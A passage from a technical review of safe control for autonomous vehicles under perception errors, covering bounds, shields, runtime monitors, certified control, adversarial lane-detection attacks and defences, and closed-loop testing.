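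When no command satisfies the rule, engineers often let the optimiser break it at a high penalty. The car still gets a command, but the guarantee no longer applies. The safety theorem also assumes that the command changes smoothly with the reading, and the 2020 paper does not settle whether the optimiser's commands do. The test system was a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance itself.

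### Choosing a route where perception is more accurate

Perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is, so a planner can reduce them by choosing a different route. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds this choice into the controller's design. A pretrained vision network extracts features from each image, and a learned projection compresses them into a few numbers. A polynomial fitted to recorded errors gives an error bound for each position.

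The planner chooses the path together with the feedback gains that correct departures from it. It also calculates a tube around the path containing every state the vehicle could reach if all the errors stayed within their limits. The whole tube has to stay clear of obstacles. Large perception errors widen the tube, so keeping it narrow favors paths through places where the errors are small.

In one test, a simulated car crossed a car park using images from an overhead camera. An almost opaque patch hid the middle of the scene. VISION-SLS planned a path around the patch, while a planner that assumed perfect readings drove through it. Each planner made 750 runs, 50 from each of 15 starting states.

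| Planner | Reached the goal safely | Broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| VISION-SLS | 98.53% | 1.6% |
| Assumes perfect readings | 93.47% | 6.53% |
| Seeks accurate readings but keeps no safety margin | 48.13% | 55.87% |

VISION-SLS still broke a constraint in 12 runs. Its guarantee applies only while the errors stay within the fitted limit. The errors stayed within this limit at 99% of 500 random test states with 1,500 calibration points, and at 91.4% with 50 points.

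The planner that assumed perfect readings succeeded in every run with a simulated quadcopter and a simulated humanoid robot. For the humanoid, it produced the same solution as VISION-SLS because the error limit was the same everywhere, so no route offered better readings. Knowing where perception works well therefore helps only if accuracy varies by location and the vehicle has a choice of routes. A car that has to keep to marked lanes has fewer options, though it could move to a lane with clearer markings.

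Leeman and colleagues also report 100% safety for their method, compared with 93% for an earlier method by Shuo Yang and colleagues. The vehicle was a one-tenth-scale racing car that used 64 lidar measurements and no camera. The 93% comes from Yang's 2023 paper, so the two methods weren't tested side by side.

Planning the 4.5-second car-park drive took 3.6 seconds. Following the plan takes only a few matrix multiplications per step, but traffic would force a car to replan often. All three office runs on a physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, were safe, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

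### Blocking unsafe actions

A vehicle that chooses among a few actions, such as left, right and straight ahead, can use a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) extends shields to sets of states. First, assuming perfect perception, a program calculates for each action in each state the lowest probability of failure within a few steps that the vehicle can still achieve after taking it. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most $\lambda$. On the road, conformal prediction supplies a set of possible states, and the vehicle may take only the actions that the shield permits in all of them.

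Suppose the set contains a position near the left edge of the lane and another near the right edge. If the vehicle is parallel to the lane, the shield might permit "straight" and "right" near the left edge and "straight" and "left" near the right edge, so only "straight" is permitted in both states. If the vehicle could also be pointing outwards at either edge, the shield might permit only "right" near the left edge and only "left" near the right edge. No action is then permitted in every state, and Scarbro and colleagues call the vehicle stuck.

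The researchers tested the shield on a simulated TurtleBot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The perception network sorted each image into one of five positions and one of three headings, for 15 states in total. They used 15% of the 5,500 images for calibration. They then built a probabilistic model of the whole system from the network's errors and calculated how often the system would fail, get stuck or complete up to 30 steps.

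Raising the coverage of the sets from 95% to 99% and 99.5% lowered the probability of failure but made the sets larger, so the vehicle got stuck more often. At 95%, it completed more drives than a vehicle with an ordinary shield that trusted every reading, but at the higher levels it was so likely to get stuck that it completed fewer. Getting stuck also explains part of the drop in failures, because it ends the drive before the vehicle can leave the taxiway.

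The available guarantee is weaker than the name "shield" suggests. With perfect perception, and if the vehicle never gets stuck, the probability of failure within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^n$$

At the strictest setting tested, $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives a limit of 96% over 30 steps, which rules out very little. Lowering the limit to 3% would take a $\lambda$ of about 0.001, and a shield that strict would permit fewer actions. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole drive under imperfect perception to future work.

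A shield needs the probabilities of moving from one state to another, but not a model of how the camera produces its images. Storing the permitted actions for every possible set of states also takes a lot of space, because 15 states form 32,767 sets and each extra state roughly doubles the number. The software can instead work out the permitted actions only for the sets that occur.

### Moving the planned path

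In openpilot, the driver-assistance software, a planner draws a path and a controller steers along it. The planner takes a weighted average of the left lane line, the right lane line and a path that the network predicts directly, with weights based on the network's confidence in the lines. This works badly if something on the road misleads the network. An attacker can lay down a patch that looks like dirt but carries a pattern designed to bend the predicted path. Confidence in the lane lines drops near the patch, so the planner relies more on the predicted path, which the patch also distorts.

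In 2021, Jiao, Liang and colleagues, in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, changed what openpilot does when confidence falls below a threshold:

1. A second network processes the image 20 times, with a random 20% of its units switched off each time. The spread of its answers, combined with the error that the network predicts for itself, gives a standard deviation for each point on each lane line.
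2. The planner moves both lines inwards by one standard deviation. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines usually meet somewhere ahead and leave a roughly triangular safe area.
3. A new path gives more weight to the line with the smaller uncertainty. The planner blends it with openpilot's original path, and the new path counts for more when confidence is lower.
4. The software stores the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence.
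5. The car brakes towards a minimum speed.

The published pseudocode reverses the test in the third step, so it would use the original path when confidence is low. The text makes clear that the researchers intended the opposite. The printed average also appears to omit a step. If the left line gets a weight of 25% and the right line 75%, averaging the lines themselves would put the path about a metre off centre in a 4 m lane. Presumably the software first shifts each line by half a lane width.

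The changes reduced the largest sideways deviation by about 67% on recorded motorway images, with the car at 20 m/s. Jiao and colleagues also ran openpilot in a driving simulator with the patch in three positions and in four versions, each altering a different share of its pixels. The car strayed 0.8 to 1.2 m from its path with the original software, enough to leave the lane, and 0.1 to 0.4 m with the modified software, which kept it in the lane. The reduction ranged from 55% to 91% across the 12 settings.

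These are large improvements, but moving a line by one standard deviation doesn't give a bound with high coverage. Even if the errors follow a bell curve, the true line lies farther in than the shifted one 16% of the time. The method also depends on the confidence score falling when the reading is wrong, and false lane lines don't always lower it. The patches in the test were designed to mislead the original openpilot, and a patch that kept the confidence high might bypass the defence. The method also has to switch off units inside the network, so it can't be used on a black box.

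### Testing the plan before acting on it

Another option is to calculate where the car could end up and intervene only if that region includes unsafe states. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this in two stages. The first calculates, layer by layer, the largest possible error in the network's output if each pixel is wrong by at most a fixed amount. The second applies this error limit, $\eta$, at every time step to calculate all the states the system could reach.

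For small offsets, the second stage is easy to do by hand for the example car. The Stanley rule keeps 95.5% of the true offset at each step, and the error in the reading adds at most $0.045\,\eta$:

$$w(t+1) = 0.955\,w(t) + 0.045\,\eta$$

Here $w$ is half the width of the set of reachable positions. It starts at $\eta$, because the first reading is also uncertain, and it stays at $\eta$ while the middle of the set moves towards the lane centre. If the first reading is 0.9 m and $\eta$ is 0.3 m, the car never goes beyond 1.2 m, so it stays in the safe band. If $\eta$ is 0.4 m, the set reaches 1.3 m and the check fails.

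A failed check doesn't mean that the car will leave the band. Wang and colleagues show this in a test on an electric motor whose speed and current both had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Both started at an estimated 0.45. With an error limit of 0.05, the check showed that three of four controllers would keep them in that range for the next 15 steps. With a limit of 0.1, the controller they examined failed the check, as any controller would have, because the possible starting values already extended to 0.55.

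Calculating the error limit is the harder stage. For one small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, changing each pixel by up to 1% of its range gave an error limit of up to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means even and 1 means odd. The calculation may overestimate the error. The researchers tested this stage on digits and the second stage on the motor, because of limits in their examples and the method's speed. The calculation also requires the network's weights and assumes that the network makes no errors on undisturbed images. An engineer with a black-box module could instead fit an error limit to logged data and keep the second stage.

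### Handing over to a fallback

When a check fails or no command is safe for the whole set, the car can switch to a simpler controller. In this design, called a simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller drives for as long as a simple, verified one could still take over safely. Besides stopping, the car can take another reading or alert a human operator, which Scarbro and colleagues mention as options for a stuck vehicle.

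The car has to switch to the fallback while it still works from every state in the set. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it can switch ten times a second, it travels another 2 m before its next chance. It therefore has to start braking once the nearest possible obstacle is less than 27 m away. If the nearest possible distance is 10 m less than the true distance, the car starts braking when the obstacle is 37 m away and stops 12 m short of it.

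A car still has to steer while it brakes. Suppose a wrong heading reading leaves it pointing 2° away from the lane's direction when the fallback takes over, and the fallback holds the wheels straight. Over the 25 m of an emergency stop, the car drifts 0.87 m sideways. A gentler stop at 3 m/s² takes 67 m, and the car drifts 2.3 m, enough to leave a 4 m lane if it started in the centre. Steering by the lane detector during the stop would avoid this drift only if the detector still worked, and the fallback exists for cases in which it may not. The fallback could instead follow the last path that passed the check, using wheel speeds and a gyroscope to track the car's movement. The tracking error grows over time, but fog doesn't affect these sensors.

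Braking early enough also depends on where the car was before the handover. Like the drone that keeps a landing area within reach, a car can prepare by leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. This slows everyday journeys but lets the car stop safely on the rare occasions when it must.

### Correcting the command against driving rules

*Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, by Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, describes M4PC, a 2026 method that does not use a bound on the perception error. M4PC uses a second perception system to decide which driving rules apply, then checks the car's command against them. The second system turns camera images into a scene graph, a list of the objects and lanes around the car and the relations between them. Each rule has a condition, such as "there is something within 10 m ahead in the same lane", and a range of permitted commands.

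In that case, the acceleration command must lie between −1 (full braking) and −0.25. If the driving system outputs 0.5, M4PC changes it to −0.25, the nearest permitted value. If the system is already braking at −0.6, M4PC leaves the command unchanged. When several rules apply, the command must lie in the overlap of their ranges, and developers have to make sure the rules don't contradict each other.

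The smallest correction isn't always enough to stop the car in time. Braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within 10 m only from speeds up to about 45 km/h. If a command of −0.25 means a quarter of that braking, the limit is 23 km/h. A rule based on stopping distance would avoid this problem, but the study's rules use fixed distances.

Toledo and colleagues tested M4PC in CARLA with three driving systems, each of which drove ten routes five times. TCP relies on a trained network, Interfuser combines a network with a hand-written controller, and Pylot consists of separate modules. The table gives average driving scores out of 100, which combine progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

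| Driving system | Without M4PC | With M4PC | With M4PC and perfect scene information |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 76.86 | 79.99 | 87.16 |
| Interfuser | 59.41 | 60.14 | 69.74 |
| Pylot | 68.96 | 75.38 | 80.53 |

The scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 23 to 33 points, so the gains in the third column could be due to chance. The larger gains with perfect scene information suggest that the correction works and the second perception system limits it. That system had trouble with very close objects and probably with distant traffic lights.

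With M4PC, TCP's stop-sign violations fell from 1.10 to 0.20 per route, but its collisions with vehicles rose from 0.10 to 0.22. For TCP, M4PC had only the two rules about stop signs, and it enforces its rules at the expense of anything they don't cover. With M4PC, Interfuser hit fewer vehicles and pedestrians but got stuck behind an obstacle 0.12 times per route, up from zero. Without M4PC, it would sometimes push slowly into the obstacle and carry on.

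M4PC needs only the raw sensor data and the final command, so it suits a driving system that is a complete black box. But its perception network isn't optimised to run in real time. In preliminary work, M4PC still reduced dangerous infractions when it checked once per second, although a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m between checks. A second network that uses the same cameras may also fail in fog. If each network misses a vehicle in 10% of foggy frames, both miss it in 1% of those frames when their errors are independent, but in 10% when they always fail together.

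Adding a different type of sensor makes shared failures less likely, and its readings can narrow the bound. If the camera's set places a stopped car 30 to 44 m away and the radar's set places it 37 to 39 m away, a controller can act on the overlap, 37 to 39 m. If the sets don't overlap, at least one is wrong. But the overlap has lower guaranteed coverage than either set. If each set has 95% coverage, the union bound guarantees only 90% for the overlap.

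### When every method brakes

A method can choose a better command from those that are safe for the whole set, but it can't create one. For distances, the near end of the set determines the highest safe speed behind a stationary obstacle. If $s_{min}$ is the smallest possible gap and $a$ is the strongest braking available, that speed is

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{2\,a\,s_{min}}$$

With braking of 8 m/s², a smallest gap of 25 m allows 72 km/h and one of 10 m allows 46 km/h. If the set extends to zero, the car has to stop, even when the road ahead is empty. A controller that exceeds this limit risks a collision that is possible under the bound.

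Steering reaches the same point when the set of possible positions is nearly as wide as the safe band. Suppose the example car's possible positions span 2.3 m, centred in the 2.5 m band, and its heading could be wrong by 3° either way. If the wheels stay straight, the car could drift towards either edge at 15 cm per second and cross the remaining 10 cm in 0.7 seconds. Turning left reduces the possible drift to the right but increases the drift to the left. Braking is the only command that helps in every case, because it reduces the drift in both directions. Halving the speed doubles the time available.

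An unnecessarily wide bound can make a car less safe as well as slower, because needless braking can cause rear-end collisions and gives the manufacturer a reason to weaken the system.

Narrowing the set is often more useful than changing the method that acts on it. Earlier readings can help do this. If a stopped car was between 30 and 44 m away and the driver's car has since moved 2 m closer, the stopped car must now be between 28 and 42 m away. If a new reading allows 34 to 50 m, the overlap is 34 to 42 m. But if any set excludes the true distance, every overlap built on it does too, so this calculation needs bounds calibrated for whole drives.

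### Choosing a method

The published results come from different vehicles and tasks, so the table compares what the methods need and how they tend to fail, not their success rates.

| Method | Bound needed | Knowledge of the car's dynamics | Computing cost while driving | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest state | Set of states for each reading | Enough to rank states by risk | Low | No single state is the riskiest, as in steering |
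| Robust linear controller | Error limit that grows away from the training data | Full linear model | Very low | Error grows too fast for any limit to hold |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | Largest error for each reading | Full model, including how fast it varies | One small optimisation per step | No command obeys the rule |
| VISION-SLS | Error limit for each position | Full model | Low, plus seconds for each new plan | Error exceeds the limit, or traffic makes the plan obsolete |
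| Conformal shield | Set of states with a chosen coverage | Probabilities of moving between coarse states | Low with few states | Vehicle gets stuck |
| Modified openpilot planner | Standard deviation for each lane point | Simple vehicle model | 20 network runs per frame | Confidence stays high when the reading is wrong |
| Reachability check | Error limit | Full model | High if calculated from the network's weights | Check fails although the car is safe |
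| Fallback | Set of states or a warning signal | Stopping distance and drift | Low | Switch comes too late or too often |
| M4PC | None | Almost none | A second perception network | Both perception systems make the same mistake |

The riskiest-state method is a strong choice for a car that only has to brake behind other vehicles, because it keeps the existing controller and its ordering assumption is easy to justify there. A controller that checks each command against both ends of the set is better suited to lane keeping. Engineers who can't change the controller can only correct its output, as M4PC does. All three methods also need a fallback for readings that leave no safe command.

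## Noticing that the bound no longer holds

A fallback only helps if something triggers it in time. An empty set of candidates is an obvious trigger, but a bound that no longer holds is rarely so easy to detect. Engineers fit a bound to one mix of roads, weather and equipment, and in a different mix the software still returns a set of ordinary size in a plausible place. If coverage fell from 91% to 50%, the car couldn't count the extra misses, because it never has access to its true state. Adaptive conformal methods don't work on most customers' cars for the same reason. In the quadcopter test, delayed camera images raised the miss rate to 11%, although each image looked normal.

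A runtime monitor is a program that looks for indirect signs of failure while the vehicle is operating. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) divides these monitors into internal and external ones. An internal monitor is part of the perception network, which learns to output its uncertainty along with its answer. An external monitor is a separate program that examines the network's inputs, its hidden layers, its outputs or data from other sensors. If the network is a black box, engineers can only use external monitors that examine its inputs, its outputs or data from other sensors.

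### Unfamiliar images

A driving system can monitor its inputs by comparing each camera image with earlier ones. Simple methods measure noise or lighting, and can detect a faulty sensor or water drops on the lens. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder is good at rebuilding images like those it trained on, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unlike the training images.

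A check on an inverse bound should compare current conditions with the log that engineers used to fit and calibrate the bound. A lane detector may have been trained on thousands of snowy images, but if the log contains no snow, nobody knows how large the detector's errors are in snow.

An unfamiliar image can still produce a correct reading. A newly painted house beside the road may look unusual without affecting the lane lines, while the shadow of an ordinary fence can shift the reading by 25 cm. Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which most detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised many false alarms and missed many errors when judged by whether the network was wrong. They recommend judging monitors this way. For a bound, the equivalent test is whether the monitor detects when the true state lies outside the set.

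### Readings that don't fit together

A monitor can use the car's speed, steering angle and heading reading to predict how much the cross-track reading should change in one step. At 2.8 m/s, the example car moves only 28 cm per step in any direction. If the detector loses a lane line and the reading jumps by 2 m in one step, the car cannot have moved that far, so the monitor can detect the error immediately.

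This check can't detect a constant bias in the distance, because the bias cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next. A constant bias in the heading is easier to detect. With a bias of 2°, the example car settles parallel to the lane with its wheels straight, but the module reports that it is pointing 2° to one side. A car pointing that way would move sideways by about 10 cm per second, but the distance reading doesn't change, so after two seconds the discrepancy is about 20 cm.

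Gradual errors are harder to detect. If a shadow shifts the distance reading by 25 cm over three seconds, each step adds less than 1 cm. The monitor can add up the changes over the three seconds, but errors in the car's measured motion add up too. A heading error of 1° produces 15 cm of false movement in that time, so the threshold would have to be higher than that.

Learned monitors can also use several frames. *TRIM* (2026) describes one for objects that a lidar detector misses. On the nuScenes driving data set, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise similar single-frame monitor. But it needs the detector's internal network values, so it isn't suitable for a black-box detector.

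A second sensor can reveal a bias that motion checks miss. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera network's output with lidar points, or check for objects detected in one camera's image but not in another's. These comparisons work best for positions and shapes, which different sensors can measure independently. The second sensor also has to be accurate enough to reveal the bias. An ordinary satellite receiver is often wrong by several metres, so comparing its position with a lane map won't reveal a 30 cm bias. Two cameras in the same fog may also produce the same error, which a comparison between them would miss. When two sensors do give different results, the monitor can't tell from the difference alone which one is wrong.

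### Predicting a violation

A monitor can predict whether the vehicle will soon be unsafe, whatever the cause, instead of looking for a faulty reading. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) tested this in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* on vehicles whose controllers turn images directly into commands, without a separate reading. Their monitors use recent images and commands to predict whether the vehicle will be safe a fixed number of frames later.

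They tested eight designs on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a Donkey Car, a small physical car with a camera. The Donkey Car counted as safe while it stayed in the right-hand lane of a two-lane track. Some designs predicted safety directly, while others first forecast what the camera would see and then judged the forecast. The table shows the lowest share of unsafe outcomes that any design wrongly predicted to be safe.

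| System | Frames ahead | Unsafe outcomes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 / 120 / 180 | 16.8% / 24.0% / 34.3% |
| Cart and pole | 10 / 20 / 30 | 3.1% / 16.9% / 28.3% |
| Donkey Car | 30 / 60 / 90 | 24.9% / 27.2% / 36.7% |

These figures overstate what an engineer could expect, because the best design often changed with distance and the engineer would have to choose one in advance. Even so, the best design missed about a quarter of the Donkey Car's unsafe outcomes when predicting 30 frames ahead, which would be 1.5 seconds of warning at 20 frames per second. The published scores don't include a separate false-alarm rate.

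The monitors performed much worse on unfamiliar images. The network that judged single images of the racing track missed 0.4% of unsafe images under normal conditions but 53% when forecasting had distorted them. Mao and colleagues then had the network adjust its weights for each new image until it gave consistent answers for slightly altered copies, which cut the miss rate to 7%. On the Donkey Car, the same change cut the rate from 18% to 9%. However, consistent answers can still be wrong, and the distortions tested came from forecasting rather than fog or glare.

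The researchers also used conformal prediction to put error limits on the predicted probability of staying safe. For the Donkey Car, the average limit was about 0.06, so a prediction of 80% would mean that between 74% and 86% of similar cases stay safe. A car could use this probability to respond gradually, for example by slowing down a little at 80% and more at 50%. But the limit depends on new cases resembling the calibration data, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the bound.

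### Evidence that a simple program can check

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a good monitor must be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and keep the car safe in a wide range of conditions. A conventional monitor can't easily do all three, because distinguishing a snowflake from a real obstacle requires complex perception software, which is very hard to verify.

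One solution is to have the main driving system gather evidence that each proposed action is safe, and have a much simpler monitor check that evidence. The evidence is a selection of sensor data called a certificate. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

The certificate contains lidar points, each marking where a laser pulse hit something, to show that the road ahead is clear. All the points must lie beyond the car's stopping distance, and the gaps between them must be smaller than a fixed limit. Any nearer object both wider and taller than that limit would have blocked at least one pulse, so no such object can be there.

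The main system may leave out points that it attributes to snow. If it wrongly leaves out the points on a fallen branch, the gap becomes too wide and the check fails. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the certificate in the confetti and rejected it when the software had left out the points on the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate, and the researchers proved that the monitor's code meets its specification.

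In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues added checks for separate moving objects. The points that make up an object must be close together and move at similar velocities, so that the software can't merge a pedestrian with a nearby car. One of their scenarios in the CARLA simulator was based on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road. The monitor found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, which would have triggered emergency braking. The checks don't yet allow for sensor noise or missing points.

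A lane certificate is less conclusive because lane markings are a convention, not a physical obstacle. Jackson and colleagues' version contains the camera image and the two proposed lane lines. The monitor first checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on a US freeway. It then uses simple edge detection to check that the image has markings where the proposed lines are.

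On recorded drives with openpilot, the monitor detected several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also raised alarms when the markings were faded or hidden by cars queuing at traffic lights. The researchers don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, nearly two time steps for the example car.

Like the simple lane-width check, this monitor would reject the 8 m lane left by a missing line but probably accept the fence shadow, which has a real edge in the image. Jackson and colleagues also tried using lidar to check that both lines lie on the ground, since reflected sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line. The monitor correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform, but a shadow on the road would pass this check too. Lane certificates require the proposed lines, so they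 can't be used with a module that outputs only distance and heading.

### How often an alarm is right

A monitor can have impressive error rates and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad frames but also raises an alarm on 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are good, and 999 of them trigger false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

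$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

The example car takes 36,000 readings an hour, so it would have about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. According to Ferreira and colleagues, one common measure in this field is the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. At that setting, fewer than 2% of the alarms in this example would be right.

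The same monitor is much more useful where errors are common. If 1 frame in 20 is bad, as might happen in thick fog, 83% of its alarms are right.

Waiting for two alarms in a row can also help. If bad frames come in long runs and the monitor's mistakes are independent, this rule catches about 90% of bad frames and raises false alarms on only 0.01% of good ones. About 90% of its alarms are then right, but it adds a delay of 0.1 seconds. In practice, the improvement would be smaller, because an unusual but harmless road surface can trigger false alarms in many consecutive frames.

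*BATON* (2026) reports false alarms per hour, a measure that is easier to relate to driving. Its models used recordings of real driving to predict, up to three seconds in advance, when control would pass between the driver and the automated system. With one false alarm per hour, they caught between 0% and 28% of these events, depending on the model and the type of event. For the type they predicted best, the median warning time was the full three seconds. Most of these events may not be perception failures, so the figures don't apply directly to a bound, but they show how few events a predictor may catch when false alarms have to be rare.

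Another way to reduce unnecessary alarms is to concentrate on errors that matter. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a missed object by how hard the car would later have to brake or swerve to avoid it, and a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose because of it. On two driving data sets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds the researchers chose. An engineer could use such ratings to decide which recorded errors a monitor has to catch. The researchers warn that the ratings can't replace tests in which the errors affect the car's driving.

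### Deliberate attacks

The error rates of bounds and monitors usually describe ordinary driving, but an attacker looks for errors that don't appear in ordinary data. Even if a bound covers 99.9% of ordinary frames, an attacker can create a frame that it doesn't cover. More ordinary data won't solve this problem. Conformal prediction won't solve it either, because a case chosen to cause a failure isn't exchangeable with the calibration drives.

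The attack on lane detection described earlier, which used patches resembling dirt, moved a simulated car running openpilot by up to 1.2 m. Xu, Ju and Wagner's *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) tested two kinds of attack on LaneNet. Changing pixels across the whole image by at most about 3% of their range removed the real lanes from LaneNet's output and replaced them with fake ones. Patches affected only the area around them, but they could still bend a detected lane enough to misdirect a car.

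As a defence, Xu and colleagues trained a small network to check each detected lane line. Their software straightens the strip of image along the line, and the network classifies the line as real or fake. This check needs only the image and the detected lines, so it should work with any lane detector. It adds about 10% to the computing time. The table shows the share of fake lanes that the network missed at three false-alarm rates. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also tries to deceive the defence.

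| Real lanes wrongly rejected | Whole image, not adaptive | Whole image, adaptive | Fixed-size patch, adaptive | Patch scaled with distance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The defence works well at a 5% false-alarm rate, but a car that checks two lines in each of ten images per second would reject a real line about once a second. At a 1% rate, it would reject one about every five seconds, and half of the fake lanes from adaptive attacks on the whole image would go undetected.

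An attacker can't change the whole image without interfering with the camera or its data, so the patch results are more relevant to an attacker who can only alter the road. The researchers tested still images and didn't have a car drive using the results. They also trained the defence on artificial lanes that start on a real line and gradually depart from it, which may not prepare it for a shadow or a missing line. A new attack could also be more effective than the ones they tried.

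Certified control can protect against tampering between the camera and the monitor. The camera digitally signs and timestamps each image, and the monitor rejects altered images and images more than 0.8 seconds old. In Jackson and colleagues' tests, the monitor detected all four kinds of simulated attack: false lane lines, altered images, old images and missing certificates. A signature doesn't help if the attacker has changed the road itself, because the camera's image is then genuine.

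### What the car should do after an alarm

An alarm means the set of possible states may be wrong, so the car shouldn't rely on it to choose a response. The car can switch to a backup sensor if it has one. Ferreira and colleagues also describe software that removes fog or noise from an image before the network processes it again. But this changes the network's errors, so engineers would need to fit and calibrate a separate bound for the cleaned images.

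If only 9% of alarms are right, the first response has to be mild. The car can stop accelerating, leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead and avoid changing lanes. This does little harm if the alarm is false, and gives the car more time to respond if the alarm is real. A repeated alarm, or alarms from two independent monitors, would justify slowing down further or starting a fallback.

Handing control to a human takes time. Ferreira and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous when the situation requires a quick reaction, and Jackson and colleagues point out that people become less alert while supervising automation. At 30 m/s, a three-second warning gives the driver only 90 m to understand the problem and act. A car that asks the driver to take over therefore needs to keep itself safe until the driver responds.

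Stopping can also be unsafe, especially on a motorway. Suppose the car and the one behind it are both travelling at 30 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the gap between them shrinks by 45 m, so they collide if they started 30 m apart. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by just 5.4 m. But the gentler stop takes ten seconds and 150 m, and the front car has to steer throughout, perhaps without reliable lane readings.

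The response should depend on what has failed. If the lane reading is unreliable but radar shows that the road ahead is clear, the car can slow down gently while following its last trusted path. If the distance to a stopped vehicle is uncertain, hard braking may be necessary despite the traffic behind. A car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle for other drivers, who may also see poorly in the fog. It is safer to reach the hard shoulder or an exit before stopping, as long as the car can still perceive the way there.

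A monitor needs a fallback that can recover the car after an alarm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts when a car will no longer be able to complete its planned route. Detection was late or missing in only 30% of the remaining failures. Most failures happened after the monitor had triggered the fallback, which couldn't always recover in dense traffic or when the car's required checkpoints left it little room to manoeuvre. These were route failures rather than perception failures, but a lane-keeping fallback could have the same weakness. Engineers should therefore test the fallback from the positions, speeds and traffic conditions in which alarms actually occur, with the faulty readings still present.

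## Testing whether the corrected system is safe

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its corrected cars stay in their lanes and don't hit the vehicle ahead, even in fog. Checking this claim requires closed-loop tests, in which the car acts on the corrected readings and its movements determine what the camera captures next. An open-loop test, or replay, takes far fewer resources. It feeds recorded images to the perception module and compares the corrected readings with the recorded true state, but the corrections don't affect how the car moves.

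### What a replay leaves out

With the constant 0.3 m bias described earlier, the uncorrected car settles 0.3 m left of the centre, and its log contains images from that position. A corrected car would have stayed near the centre. If a shadow causes the module to make an error only when the car is near the centre, that error will not appear in the log.

A replay also returns the car to its recorded path in every frame, so small errors can't add up. For example, a 5° heading bias in a replay makes the steering command 5° off in each frame but never produces the 54 cm sideways shift calculated earlier.

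*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for models that plan a path from camera images. The distance between a model's planned path and the human driver's path barely predicted its closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). A newer open-loop score that takes safety into account predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models, though one model ranked third on that score and fifth in closed-loop driving. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that even the latest version of the benchmark that uses this newer score renders its views in advance near the human driver's path, so models never receive views that result from their own plans.

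In a hybrid test such as *DriveE2E* (2025), the test car drives freely while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. This is a poor test of a correction that makes the car brake early, because a recorded car behind won't slow down in response and may run into the test car where a real driver would have braked. Measuring the risk of rear-end collisions requires simulated vehicles behind the test car that react to it.

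Replays are still the least resource-intensive way to measure how often the bound contains the true state, how wide the bound is, and how often a monitor raises false alarms. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends supporting a claim with at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

### Four comparisons

A success rate for the corrected car means little without the results of other cars in the same scenarios.

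| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect readings | Can the controller do the task at all? |
| Uncorrected module | How many failures does the correction prevent, and does it cause new ones? |
| Fixed safety margin | Does the learned bound do better than a constant? |
| Slower driving | Would a lower speed prevent as many failures for the same loss of time? |

Miao and colleagues compared their corrected car with one given perfect readings and one using the uncorrected module, but not with a slower car or one using a fixed margin.

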